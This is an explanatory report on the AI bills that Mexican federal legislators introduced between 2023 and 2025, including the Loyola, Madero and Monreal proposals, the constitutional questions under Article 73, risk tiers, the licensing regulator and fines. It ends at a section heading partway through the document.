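# Mexican legislators' federal bills on artificial intelligence, 2023–2025

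## How Mexico's Congress makes laws, and who Ricardo Monreal is

From 2023 to 2025, members of Mexico's Congress introduced many bills to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Some would have created a complete AI law with its own regulator and fines, and others would have changed the Constitution so that Congress could pass such a law later. None had led to a general AI law by early December 2026. In July, El Economista reported in *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) that Congress had regulated AI only through narrow reforms, such as rules on cloning performers' voices. On 3 December, President Claudia Sheinbaum called regulation indispensable but said discussion of it would start in 2027, according to Gutierrez (2026), in *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México*.

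According to a commonly repeated figure, there have been more than 60 AI-related bills in the federal Congress since 2020. That total includes both proposals for a whole AI statute and one-article changes to the criminal code on faked images, so it is best treated as a rough measure of interest, not as a count of competing AI laws.

Legislators from both the governing party and the opposition sponsored bills. Members of Morena (the National Regeneration Movement), which has governed since 2018, proposed the best-known ones, including Ricardo Monreal's. A deputy from the conservative opposition party PAN (National Action Party) proposed one of the first, in 2023. In November 2026, Patricia Mercado, a deputy from the smaller opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano, was preparing a bill with a fellow deputy, Mariana Benítez, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas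 para ley de IA* (2026).

### From initiative to law

Congress has two chambers, a Chamber of Deputies (Cámara de Diputados) with 500 members and a Senate with 128. The statute that organises its work, the Congreso de la Unión's *Ley Orgánica del Congreso General de los Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (1999), defines a Legislature as three years and sets each legislative year from 1 September to 31 August. Deputies are elected for one Legislature and senators for two. The bills in this report fall in the 65th Legislature (2021–2024) and the 66th (2024–2027), written as LXV and LXVI in Spanish-language records.

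A bill begins as an initiative (*iniciativa*), the text its sponsor introduces before any committee or chamber has approved it. Under Article 71 of the Constitution, the president, any deputy or senator, the state legislatures and a sufficiently large group of citizens can file one. A single legislator can therefore propose an entire AI law without party backing and with little effort. An initiative normally opens with a statement of reasons and ends with the proposed legal text.

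The chamber prints the initiative in its gazette, the official daily record of its business. These gazettes are the best evidence of who proposed what and when. One initiative in the Cámara de Diputados' *Anexo II-1-2* (2026), an annex to the deputies' gazette of 14 January 2026, opens with the sponsor's name, party and Legislature, followed by the articles that entitle the sponsor to file it. Press reports of a new "AI law" usually refer to an initiative at this early stage.

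The chamber's presiding officer then sends the initiative to the committees that must study it, a step called referral (*turno*). A bill on AI involves science, justice, telecommunications and often the budget, so it may go to two or more committees, which have to agree on a common text.

Those committees write the committee report (*dictamen*), their decision on the initiative. They can recommend approval, rewrite the text, merge several initiatives on the same subject or recommend rejection. The full chamber normally cannot vote without a report. Most initiatives from individual legislators never get past committee, and many are never voted down. To avoid this delay, the president may mark up to two initiatives as preferential at the opening of each ordinary session, and the chamber that receives one must vote on it within 30 days. Legislators lack this power and have only a weak remedy.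 If a committee has held a bill for a month without reporting, Article 72 of the Constitution allows someone to present the same bill in the other chamber, where the process starts again.

If the report reaches the floor, the chamber votes first on the bill as a whole and then on any articles that members have singled out for separate debate. An ordinary law needs a majority of those present. The bill then goes to the other chamber, which repeats the process with its own committees. If that chamber changes the text, the changed parts go back to the first chamber. Once both have approved the same wording, the president can return the bill with objections, which Congress can override with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. The president can instead publish the bill in the Diario Oficial de la Federación, the federal government's official journal, and it is not binding until then.

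Congress ordinarily sits from September to mid-December and from February to the end of April. Between sessions, a Permanent Commission of 19 deputies and 18 senators receives initiatives and refers them to committees, but it cannot pass laws. Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of Morena's group in the Chamber of Deputies, submitted a proposed constitutional amendment on AI this way in August 2026, which La Verdad covered in *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026).

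### Initiatives that never get a report

Pending initiatives do not automatically lapse when a Legislature ends, and the rules for them differ between the chambers. Until 2010 both chambers worked under a joint rulebook, the Congreso de la Unión's *Reglamento para el Gobierno Interior del Congreso General* (1934). Notes printed with it date the Senate's own rules to September 2010, and the deputies have had theirs since January 2011.

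Article 219 of the Senate's rules sets out a procedure for the lapse of bills that senators filed in the previous legislative year and that committees failed to report on in time. In practice the Senate has applied it loosely. In an order signed on 25 April 2024, the *Acuerdo de la Mesa Directiva para dar conclusión a las iniciativas*, the Senate's governing board admitted that the chamber had chosen to keep various overdue bills alive during the 64th and 65th Legislatures.

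As the 65th Legislature closed, the board drafted the order to clear that backlog and submitted it to the full Senate. Its central clause ends the procedure for every senator's initiative that dated from before 30 April 2024 and still had no committee report. The files go to the Senate's historical archive. Later initiatives continue under the ordinary rules, and anyone with the right to file bills can propose the same thing again. The board's reasons were that a growing pile of old bills burdened the committees and that many of the proposals were out of date.

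The text's explanatory paragraphs refer to initiatives from before September 2023, but its operative clause sets a later cut-off of 30 April 2024. The later date applies because the operative clause is the part with legal effect. The clause therefore covers senators' bills from the months in between, such as the AI law that Monreal proposed in early 2024, although the explanatory paragraphs do not mention that period.

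The Senate's Article 219 does not apply in the other chamber, so none of this determines what happens to bills that deputies filed. The article may also change, because in January 2026 three Morena senators proposed an entirely new Senate rulebook. Their initiative appears in the same annex of the Cámara de Diputados.

### Changing the Constitution, and why Article 73 matters

A constitutional amendment goes through the same stages but needs more support. Article 135 requires the votes of two thirds of the members present in each chamber, or 334 deputies and 86 senators if every seat is filled and every member is present. A majority of the legislatures of the 31 states and Mexico City, at least 17 of 32, must then approve the amendment.

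Those numbers are high, but the governing coalition can reach them. In September 2024 Morena and its allies, the Green Party and the Labour Party, secured exactly 86 Senate votes for a sweeping judicial reform. An AI amendment might well attract opposition votes that the judicial reform did not, so the number of votes required does not alone explain why Congress has been slow.

The Cámara de Diputados' press bulletin *Cumple con declaratoria de publicidad dictamen que reforma Reglamento de la Cámara* (March 2023) describes a committee report that would require deputies to file constitutional amendments separately from changes to ordinary laws. Under that rule, a deputy would need one initiative to give Congress the power to legislate on AI and another to propose the AI law itself.

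The amendment most often discussed concerns Article 73, which lists the subjects on which the federal Congress may legislate. AI was not on the list after the reforms published up to 2 June 2026, according to Flores Alcántara (2026) in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*. Under Article 124, powers that the Constitution does not expressly give to the federation belong to the states or to Mexico City. Flores Alcántara concludes that the states can claim scope to pass their own AI laws, and warns that this could produce 31 definitions of AI, with different authorities and incompatible penalties, for systems that operate across the whole country.

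That outcome is still some way off. El Imparcial, in *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026), counted about 200 AI initiatives in the state congresses by August 2026. The states had approved 39 of them, but only two states had defined AI.

Although Article 73 of the Constitution does not mention artificial intelligence, it already lets Congress legislate on telecommunications, information and communication technologies, commerce, and personal data held by private parties. A bill's sponsor can argue that much of what AI companies do falls under one of these headings, and can propose a law on that basis without amending the Constitution. How far this argument extends is disputed, but it is easier to make for an online platform than for software that a state hospital or municipal police force uses.

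Mexico's Congress passes both federal laws and general laws. A federal law binds people and federal authorities in matters that belong to the federation. One example is the consumer protection law, which a federal agency enforces. A general law divides responsibility for a subject among the federation, the states and the municipalities, and binds all three. The General Health Law, for example, sets out which health services and controls fall to the national government and which to the states.

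A federal AI law could be quicker to pass, since its sponsors might rely on powers that Congress already holds, but it would largely not cover state governments' own use of AI. A general law could also cover a state's schools, prosecutors and hospitals, but Congress needs a constitutional basis for dividing responsibility for a subject among levels of government. A special Senate committee on AI took that view in a working document published in July 2025. According to El Economista, the plan was to amend Article 73 and Article 3, which covers education, then issue a general law, and then bring 17 other pieces of legislation into line with it. Monreal took both approaches, proposing a federal law in 2024 and a constitutional amendment in 2025.

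### Risk tiers and the European model

Most of the larger bills sort AI systems into risk tiers according to the harm they could do, with more duties for riskier systems. Mexican sponsors cite as their model the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. The Act bans a short list of practices, including "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated settings. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, must assess and reduce risks, document how the system works, keep records and allow for human oversight. Lighter transparency duties apply to systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no new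 obligations. The Senate committee's 2025 document follows the same outline, according to El Economista, with three lower classes beneath the prohibited uses, which include cognitive manipulation. Because the duties depend on the tier, the important questions about any such bill are who assigns a system to its tier and whether that authority has the staff to check.

### Ricardo Monreal's offices

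Monreal entered the Senate in September 2018 and served through the 64th and 65th Legislatures. For most of that time he led Morena's senators and chaired the Senate's Political Coordination Board (Junta de Coordinación Política), where party leaders negotiate. He gave up the leadership for part of 2023 to seek his party's presidential nomination. He proposed his federal AI law while still a senator. On 1 September 2024, when the 66th Legislature opened, he moved to the Chamber of Deputies as leader of Morena's group there. The Chamber's official debate record, the *Diario de los Debates*, lists him among Morena's deputies in April 2025.

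In Mexico, the leader of a chamber's majority party has considerable control over which bills the chamber considers. Each party leader's vote on the Political Coordination Board is weighted by the size of their group, so a leader whose party holds more than half the seats can carry a decision alone. The Board proposes the members and chairs of committees. Its members and the chamber's president also set the legislative programme and the agenda for each sitting. A bill that the majority leader favours can therefore get a prompt committee report and a place on the agenda, while an opposition deputy's bill may get neither.

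That influence does not extend to the Senate, whose agenda Monreal cannot set, and Morena's legislators seldom act on a major subject before a president from their own party does. In July 2026 he announced that AI regulation would be a priority for the session beginning in September (Vázquez, 2026, *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa*). Less than two weeks before that session was due to close, Sheinbaum was still describing it as a debate for the following year.

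## 2023: the first bills, from an ethics council to rules on use

Ignacio Loyola Vera, a PAN deputy from the state of Querétaro, proposed the earliest of the main bills. He was an agronomist and secretary of the Energy Committee, according to the OECD's biographical page *Ignacio Loyola*. His *Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica* (Law for the Ethical Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics) is dated 23 May 2023, and the Senate's gazette printed it the next day. The deputy's bill appeared in the other chamber's gazette because Congress was in recess and the Permanent Commission was receiving initiatives.

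Loyola relied on clause XVII of Article 73, which lets Congress legislate on information and communication technologies. He reasoned that AI is an information technology because it uses algorithms to process large amounts of data. By that reasoning, Congress could legislate on AI without first needing a constitutional amendment, though this was still disputed in 2025.

Loyola presented the law as overdue. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, and he complained that Mexico had set up nothing to apply it. The Mexican government had published an AI strategy in 2018, but the next government's digital strategy did not explicitly mention AI.

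### Loyola's ethics council

The bill has 19 articles in three chapters. The first chapter gives the aims and definitions. It defines AI as the scientific discipline of creating programs that perform operations comparable to those of the human mind, such as learning or logical reasoning. Loyola took this definition from the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary. It describes a field of study, so a company could not use it to tell whether the law covered its product. The bill has no risk tiers, so the same duties would have applied to a spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants.

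The second chapter creates the Mexican Council of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, with 14 members:

- one person appointed by the president;
- two from the National Conference of Science and Technology, two from the public research system and one from Conacyt, the federal science council;
- one from the National Human Rights Commission and one from the national statistics institute;
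- two from civil society and two from business organisations;
- two from Congress, preferably a senator and a deputy from the science committees.

Members would serve four-year terms and elect a president from among themselves for two years. The bill does not specify who would choose the civil society and business members, and it provides no funding.

Article 3 describes the council as autonomous in its decisions, but no article obliges anyone to follow them. The council would have monitored compliance with ethical protocols, promoted a national network for statistics on AI use and reported to the Chamber of Deputies every year. Its strongest power came from Article 15, which would have required every public or private body in the country to tell the council about its use of AI or robotics. The bill sets no deadline for reporting and no threshold, so, read literally, the requirement would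 cover even a small shop with a chatbot.

Under the bill's third chapter, binding rules on the development, research and use of AI would have come from Official Mexican Standards (Normas Oficiales Mexicanas), the technical regulations that federal agencies issue on matters such as food labelling. The council could only guide and advise on drafting these standards, and the bill does not specify which agency would issue them or what they would cover. The only direct prohibition, in Article 18, forbids the misuse of AI for social manipulation, discrimination or violating the rule of law, but the article does not define these terms.

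The bill sets no scale of penalties. Under Article 7, the council's members would report any breach they detected to a "Mexican Council of Science, Technology and Innovation" for the appropriate legal sanctions. The bill does not define that body or identify the law it would apply, so an authority could have punished a company only if another law already penalised its conduct.

### The March 2023 date and the academic criticism

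The bill may have had an earlier version. Mendoza Becerril and Silva López (2024), in *Análisis de la propuesta de la Ley para la Regulación Ética*, date Loyola's initiative to 30 March 2023, give it a title that does not mention robotics, and describe articles that differ from those in the gazette. A draft existed by 30 March, because the May text cites a foundation's memorandum on it from 8 March.

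| Article | As Mendoza Becerril and Silva López describe it | In the text of May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Principles for developing and using AI | Definitions |
| 8 | Ban on social scoring, control and mass surveillance | The council's annual report |
| 9 | Developers and users answer for what AI systems decide | Council members must obey the Constitution and the law |
| 13 | Creation of the ethics council | Publication of the council's documents |
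| 16 and 17 | Fines, suspension of activities and closure of premises | Existing data and intellectual property laws apply; ethical principles |

These differences go well beyond renumbering. Loyola may have filed or circulated a first version in March and replaced it in May, or the scholars may have made a mistake. The May text mentions a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance only in the statement of reasons, where Loyola summarises UNESCO's recommendation. Congress sent the May version to committee.

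Much of the scholars' criticism applies to that version too. They object that the bill lists general principles without showing how to apply them, and that it leaves out the council's funding and the means of enforcement. Their complaint that it does not define the council's structure applies less well to the May text, which sets out the membership and terms of office. They also see no clear way for civil society to take part, although it has two of the 14 seats. They praise the bill's emphasis on transparency, but in the May text transparency duties fall mainly on the council itself, and no article requires a company to explain an automated decision.

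### The Science Committee and the October forum

The bill went to the Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation, and the Budget Committee was to give an opinion, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Boletín No. 4474* (2023). Other PAN deputies had signed it. The Science Committee's chair, Javier López Casarín, belonged to the Green Party, an ally of Morena, so Loyola needed the governing coalition's help to get a committee report on the bill.

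In October 2023 the committee held a forum on regulating AI, with panels on education, cybersecurity and business. López Casarín told the audience that the committee was working on a report on Loyola's bill. The Cámara de Diputados' *Boletín No. 5253* (2023) does not give a date for that report or indicate whether it would recommend approval.

The participants disagreed about timing. Loyola had argued in his bill that regulation would come too late if Congress waited until AI was in general use. Alejandra Lagunes Soto Ruíz, a Green Party senator, thought that Mexico first had to guarantee universal connectivity, digital and financial inclusion, education and the rule of law. The lawyer Kiyoshi Tsuru wanted immediate action, but also a thorough comparison with bills from other countries.

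They also differed on what a law should cover. David Morales González, an academic at the Acatlán faculty of higher studies, urged legislators to regulate the use of AI but not its development. Hugo Rodríguez Reséndiz, an engineering professor in Querétaro, preferred rules that could adapt to teaching and learning to a punitive law. Isabel Davara, a lawyer, emphasized explaining algorithms and disclosing what happens to people's data. Loyola's bill settled none of these demands, so its council would have had to turn them into advice on standards.

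### Madero's prohibitions and fines

A month later, Gustavo Madero Muñoz proposed a law with specific prohibitions, a complaints procedure and fines. He was a senator in the Grupo Plural, a small group outside the party benches. He signed the bill for the *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence) on 27 November 2023, and the Senate's gazette published it the next day.

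Despite the title, the bill's 22 articles cover the development and sale of AI as well as its use. The bill aims to prevent discrimination and to protect personal data and intellectual property. It defines AI as computer systems that produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence the environments they interact with. This definition is easier to apply than Loyola's because it describes a product by what it does. The bill's definition of "developer" includes companies, public bodies and universities, even those that only do research.

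Article 4 prohibits five things:

- selling a system that uses subliminal techniques likely to cause users physical or psychological harm;
- selling or using a system that exploits a group's vulnerability, through age or disability, to change someone's behaviour substantially;
- developing and selling a service that produces discriminatory treatment, stereotypes or any difference in treatment because of membership of a group;
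- identifying people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces, in real time in public places;
- using AI to alter images, audio, video or data in order to pass them off as true or influence users in that way.

The first, second and fourth prohibitions closely follow the European Commission's 2021 proposal, although Madero left out its ban on social scoring. His exceptions for biometric identification were also wider. He allowed it without a judge's permission for finding possible victims, for locating or identifying someone who had committed any crime, and for national security. The third prohibition, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, "any difference in treatment" could rule out a service designed to help speakers of an indigenous language.

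The bill puts everything outside its five prohibitions in a single class, with no higher tier for systems used in hiring, credit or medicine. Users would have a right to know that AI had helped produce a result and which sources of information the system had used. The second right would be hard to honour with a language model, because its answers draw on patterns from an enormous body of text. Oddly, Article 6 places the duty on "artificial intelligence systems" rather than on the companies that run them. Developers would have to ensure that their systems put people's safety and well-being first, but the bill sets no tests or documentation requirements for showing this.

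Madero gave enforcement to an existing federal agency, the National Copyright Institute (Instituto Nacional del Derecho de Autor). That choice makes sense for disputes about artists' work, but much less for police cameras or subliminal manipulation, which have little to do with copyright.

Under the bill, anyone with an interest in the matter could file a complaint. The developer or seller would have five working days to reply, with a possible extension of five more, and the institute would then have at most five working days to decide. The parties could settle at any point, and either could challenge the decision through an administrative appeal or in court. The institute could not open an investigation without a complaint. The bill provides for notifying only the developer or seller, although three of the five prohibitions cover the use of AI. It is unclear how a complaint would proceed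 against someone who had only used a commercial tool to fake a video.

The institute could issue a warning or impose a fine of 100 to 2,000 UMA. The UMA, Mexico's official unit for calculating fines, was worth 103.74 pesos in 2023, so the range was about 10,400 to 207,500 pesos, or roughly 600 to 12,000 US dollars. The amount would depend on intent, harm, repeat offences and ability to pay. Even the maximum would have been small for a large technology company. The listed penalties do not include ordering a prohibited system off the market. Civil and criminal liability under other laws would remain.

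Madero cited two clauses of Article 73 of the Constitution without explaining how either applied to AI. The opening of the bill cites clause X, a list of subjects that includes commerce. The statement of reasons cites clause XXXI, which lets Congress pass the laws it needs to exercise powers the Constitution already grants. Commerce is a plausible basis for rules on selling AI systems, but a weak one for rules on police surveillance. Madero did not cite the clause on personal data held by private parties, even though data protection was one of his three aims.

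### The senators' proposal to amend Article 73

Two months before Madero's bill, senators from several parties had proposed an amendment to give Congress express power over AI, cybersecurity and "neurorights" by adding them to the subjects in Article 73. Neurorights are proposed protections for mental privacy once devices can read or influence brain activity.

*Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (MVS Noticias, 2023) named four of the senators behind it: Eduardo Ramírez Aguilar of Morena, Xóchitl Gálvez of PAN, Beatriz Paredes of the PRI (Institutional Revolutionary Party) and Emilio Álvarez Icaza of the Grupo Plural. Álvarez Icaza sat in the same group as Madero, who later filed his bill as though Congress already had the power. The senators cited US research on how AI could affect wages and employment, including well-paid jobs.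 They also pointed to the spread of cybercrime.

Support from both sides mattered because the amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and such support was unusual at the time. PAN, the PRI and a third opposition party, the PRD, had agreed not to approve any constitutional change proposed by the president until after 2024. Loyola wrote and promoted that pact, according to the OECD biography. The pact did not rule out the AI amendment because senators had proposed it.

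Neurorights returned in July 2024, when Lagunes Soto Ruíz (2024), in *Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías*, proposed a general law on the subject.

### The National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence

While these bills waited, Lagunes also tried to build agreement on what AI policy should contain. She promoted the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, ANIA), which brought together officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. Sources usually date its start to April 2023. Tec de Monterrey, a private university that took part, says the alliance was formally established before its first national meeting that October. The alliance had no legal authority, so its influence depended on persuading legislators and the government.

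Lagunes organised six working groups with the alliance on what new legislation should cover. She concluded that it needed three main parts, Vocero reported: ethics, human rights and innovation. Under ethics she included data integrity, algorithmic transparency and responsibility for how people develop and use AI. The need for a "sandbox" also came up in the alliance's discussions, according to the OECD's *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*. A sandbox is a controlled setting where companies can test new systems under supervision, an option that neither Loyola nor Madero had included.

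The alliance's main product was a proposed national AI agenda for 2024–2030, presented in the Senate on 15 May 2024, according to Galicia Abogados' *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Mexico 2024-2030* (2024). Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024) credited it to INAI, the data protection institute, whose commissioners led the presentation. The OECD lists the alliance as coordinator, working with UNESCO. The agenda put people and human rights first and discussed a possible national AI strategy. No committee had to report on it because it was a policy proposal, not an initiative.

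On 3 July 2024 UNESCO (2024) launched an assessment of Mexico's readiness for AI, prepared with the alliance and more than 250 participants. Lagunes helped present it in the Senate. In April 2025 the alliance presented its agenda, with eight policy recommendations, to the new Senate committee on AI (Mexico Business News, *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals*, 2025). It also gave the committee specific proposals for regulation and data on how widely Mexico had adopted AI.

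## 2024: Monreal's proposed federal AI law

In early 2024, while the alliance was still drafting its agenda, Ricardo Monreal proposed a complete AI law, the *Ley Federal que Regula la Inteligencia Artificial* (Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence). Companies would have needed a federal regulator's permission before offering AI systems in Mexico, and could have been fined up to a tenth of their annual income for breaking the rules. Neither Loyola nor Madero had proposed anything nearly as strict.

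Sources give different dates for the bill's presentation. *Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico*, a client note from the law firm Basham (Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues, 2024), gives 27 February. *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including prohibition of goods and services*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology legislation, gives 28 February. *Mexico*, a legal guide from the law firm Galicia Abogados (García Giorgana, Careaga and colleagues, 2024), gives 2 April. Both law firms name Monreal as the only sponsor, and none of the three sources identifies the committees that received the bill.

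The one-day gap is easy to explain, since the Senate's gazette had also printed Madero's bill the day after he signed it. The April date is harder to explain, but Monreal may have released a draft in February and formally filed it five weeks later. *Regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el mundo*, a first-person column in Plaza de Armas, fits that explanation, because its writer, almost certainly Monreal, had made a proposed AI law public and was inviting comments to improve it. The column dates from late March at the earliest, because it discusses a United Nations resolution from that month. But a senator can also invite comments on a bill he has already filed, so the column does not establish when Monreal filed his.

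### Who and what the bill covered

The bill applied to developers, providers and users of AI. According to Athié Cervantes and colleagues, it covered foreign companies if they offered services in Mexico or if people in Mexico used the information their systems generated. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. Without such a rule, a company could run its software on servers in Texas, send only the results to a Mexican client and argue that Mexican law did not apply.

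Monreal defined AI systems by reference to computer programs capable of calculations, operations, research or reasoning comparable to those of the human mind. This only slightly resembles the European definition, although García Giorgana and colleagues found the two very similar. The EU Act describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Monreal's definition is closer to the dictionary entry that Loyola used, and could cover a payroll spreadsheet. Such breadth did little harm in Loyola's bill, because the ethics council could only advise, but Monreal's definition helped to decide who needed a licence.

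### The three risk tiers

The bill sorted systems into unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk.

The top tier contained systems capable of causing severe physical or psychological harm, and systems that used biometric identification without consent. The bill would have prohibited their sale, distribution and use, according to Digital Policy Alert. The first test is very broad because it depends on what a system could do, not on its purpose. A driverless car or a surgical robot, for example, is capable of causing severe physical harm. The EU Act avoids this problem by banning particular practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, and regulating dangerous machines in other ways.

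The bill's test for biometrics also differed from the EU's. The EU restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions for serious threats, generally with prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. Monreal's bill required the consent of the people being scanned. A gym could have scanned the faces of members who agreed, but police could not have used the technology to find a fugitive unless the bill contained an exception for them.

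Monreal's bill would have allowed high-risk systems but required a thorough assessment, human oversight and approval before launch, according to FairNow's *Overview* (2024), a guide from a company that sells AI compliance software. Low-risk systems would have had to meet basic monitoring and transparency standards. The bill had no fourth tier like the EU's, so it put spam filters in the same class as chatbots.

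### Permission from a telecommunications regulator

The regulator under Monreal's bill would have been the Federal Telecommunications Institute (Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones, IFT), an autonomous body that supervised telephone, internet and broadcasting companies. The IFT would have authorised and supervised AI providers, imposed penalties and resolved disputes.

Sources disagree on which AI systems would have needed authorisation. Athié Cervantes and colleagues describe it as a condition for offering any AI system in Mexico, even a free one, while FairNow limits it to high-risk systems. Under the broader reading, the IFT would have had to rule on every chatbot, spam filter and free photo app that reached Mexican users. The narrower reading fits a law based on risk tiers much better, since a universal licence would impose the heaviest duty on even the most harmless products. But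 the lawyers' specific mention of free systems is hard to dismiss, and a cautious company would have had to plan for the broader requirement.

Even the narrower version went beyond the EU Act. In Europe, the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, declare that they comply and enter them in a public database. Outside bodies check some systems, mainly certain biometric ones, and the authorities mostly intervene after a product is on sale. Under Monreal's bill, a backlog at the IFT alone could have kept a product off the market.

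García Giorgana and colleagues report that people saw the IFT as the natural regulator for AI because of its technical knowledge. It also had years of experience in granting concessions and fining large companies. But its expertise was in networks and radio spectrum, while the systems most likely to count as high-risk concern hiring, credit, medicine and policing. The alliance's agenda, published that May, instead recommended strengthening several existing regulators, including those for data protection, consumers and elections, and creating a National Digital Agency with an AI office to coordinate the government's work.

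To address the shortage of expertise, Monreal proposed a National Artificial Intelligence Commission of scientists to advise the IFT. The commission would also have helped oversee compliance, according to FairNow, but the IFT would have kept the power to authorise and punish. Loyola had reserved four of his council's 14 seats for civil society and business, neither of which would have been represented on Monreal's commission.

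### Duties, rights and fines

Besides requiring assessment and human oversight of high-risk systems, the bill required providers to monitor their products continuously and tell users when they were interacting with AI.

Two further duties concerned copyright. Under Article 18, anyone registering a work would have had to declare whether AI had generated all or part of it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including copyright protection regulation*. Mexican copyright does not depend on registration, so an author could have avoided the declaration by not registering. The second duty, described by FairNow, was much more demanding because it required rights holders' consent before their material could be used to train an AI system. The developer of a large language model, trained on text from millions of websites, would have had almost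 no practical way to comply. European law, by contrast, generally lets companies mine lawfully accessible text for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out.

The bill offered less to people affected by AI. It would have banned biometric identification without consent and given users the right to know they were dealing with a machine. The published summaries mention neither compensation nor a right to an explanation of an automated decision, which the EU Act grants in many high-risk cases. The IFT's power to resolve disputes might have given people somewhere to complain.

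Penalties included warnings, fines and the suspension of a system. Athié Cervantes and colleagues put the maximum fine at 10% of the offender's annual income, while FairNow attributes that figure to other reports. The figure is plausible because the telecommunications law of the time already allowed the IFT to fine a company up to 10% of its income for operating without a concession.

| | EU AI Act | Monreal's bill |
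|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four | Three |
| Before a high-risk system goes on sale | Usually the maker's own assessment, sometimes an outside check | Assessment and IFT authorisation |
| Supervisor | Authorities that each member state chooses, with an EU office for general-purpose models | IFT, with a scientific commission as adviser |
| Largest fine | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | 10% of annual income |

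### Example: software that screens job applicants

If a Canadian company sold a supermarket chain in Monterrey software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, the bill would apply both because the company was offering a service in Mexico and because a Mexican employer was using the rankings.

The software would probably be high-risk. The EU Act expressly puts recruitment in that class, and Nemko Digital's *Mexico AI Regulation* does the same in its outline of the Mexican proposal. That outline is weak evidence, because it names a body called CONAIA, instead of the IFT, as the authorising body and may describe another version of the proposal. If the company added a video interview that identified applicants by their faces without their consent, the product would be prohibited.

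Before selling the software, the company would have to:

1. assess its risks;
2. arrange for a person to supervise the rankings and correct them;
3. apply to the IFT and wait for authorisation.

The assessment would have a real risk to examine. Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* how such tools can discriminate. They treat an employer's past hires as a model of the ideal candidate, so they can learn to screen out disabled people if the employer has rarely hired them.

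Once the software was on sale, the company would have to keep monitoring it and tell users that they were dealing with AI. This might not help applicants, because the user of a screening tool is arguably the supermarket's personnel department, and a rejected applicant may never see the software.

If the software were classified as low-risk, the company would not need the assessment. Athié Cervantes and colleagues interpret the bill as still requiring the IFT's authorisation in that case, while FairNow interprets it as requiring none.

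If the 10% limit applied to a company's whole revenue, a company with revenue of 500 million pesos could be fined up to 50 million pesos, or about 2.9 million US dollars at the exchange rate of early 2024. That is about 240 times the maximum in Madero's bill. If only Mexican income counted, and the company had 40 million pesos of it, the maximum would be 4 million pesos.

Monreal's percentage is higher than the EU's, but his maximum fine can still be lower. For breaches of most high-risk duties, the EU's limit is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, except that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. The Canadian company's European limit would be the equivalent of 15 million pesos if it were small enough to qualify, but €15 million, more than five times Monreal's limit, if it had too many employees.

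Fines would be hard to collect. García Giorgana and colleagues warned that most AI developers were likely to be abroad, and that Mexican authorities would need other countries' help even to serve them with legal papers. The IFT's most effective penalty might have been to refuse or suspend authorisation, which would hurt any company that wanted to keep its Mexican customers.

### Monreal's reasons and his critics

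The Plaza de Armas column argued that AI should be regulated because its use could harm privacy, democracy and security. It said that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 had put AI on everyone's phone, and that technology was developing much faster than the law, so the state had to create legal mechanisms to make AI drive development. The column called the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 to 46, an important advance, but acknowledged that the Act was imperfect and that Europeans' rights remained at risk.

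Athié Cervantes and colleagues thought that the bill was heavily influenced by the EU and by a bill then before Chile's Congress. They worried that a system built on authorisations and fines could significantly affect the development and sale of AI in Mexico. García Giorgana and colleagues called the bill a shorter version of the European regulation. Brevity is a drawback here, because much of the EU Act consists of lists of high-risk uses, exceptions and procedures that companies need in order to know what they must do.

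Monreal came closest to replying when he invited comments, and the column did not defend licensing. Not every outside observer opposed the general approach. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, a leaflet from the public affairs consultancy Boutique Asuntos Públicos (2024), recommended risk tiers, clear prohibitions and a national supervisory body, provided that they did not undermine innovation.

Ricaurte and colleagues objected to Mexico's AI policymaking in general, without singling out Monreal's bill. Several of them had represented Mexico in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. They argued that the people most exposed to harm, among them indigenous peoples, disabled people, migrants and platform workers, had not meaningfully participated in any of the processes so far. They wanted specific rules for police and military use, and studies of a system's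 effect on human rights before, during and after its introduction. Monreal's commission of scientists would not have met the demand for participation. The bill's required risk assessment might have covered part of what they wanted from the human rights studies, depending on what the IFT made companies examine.

### A national strategy and another attempt at Article 73

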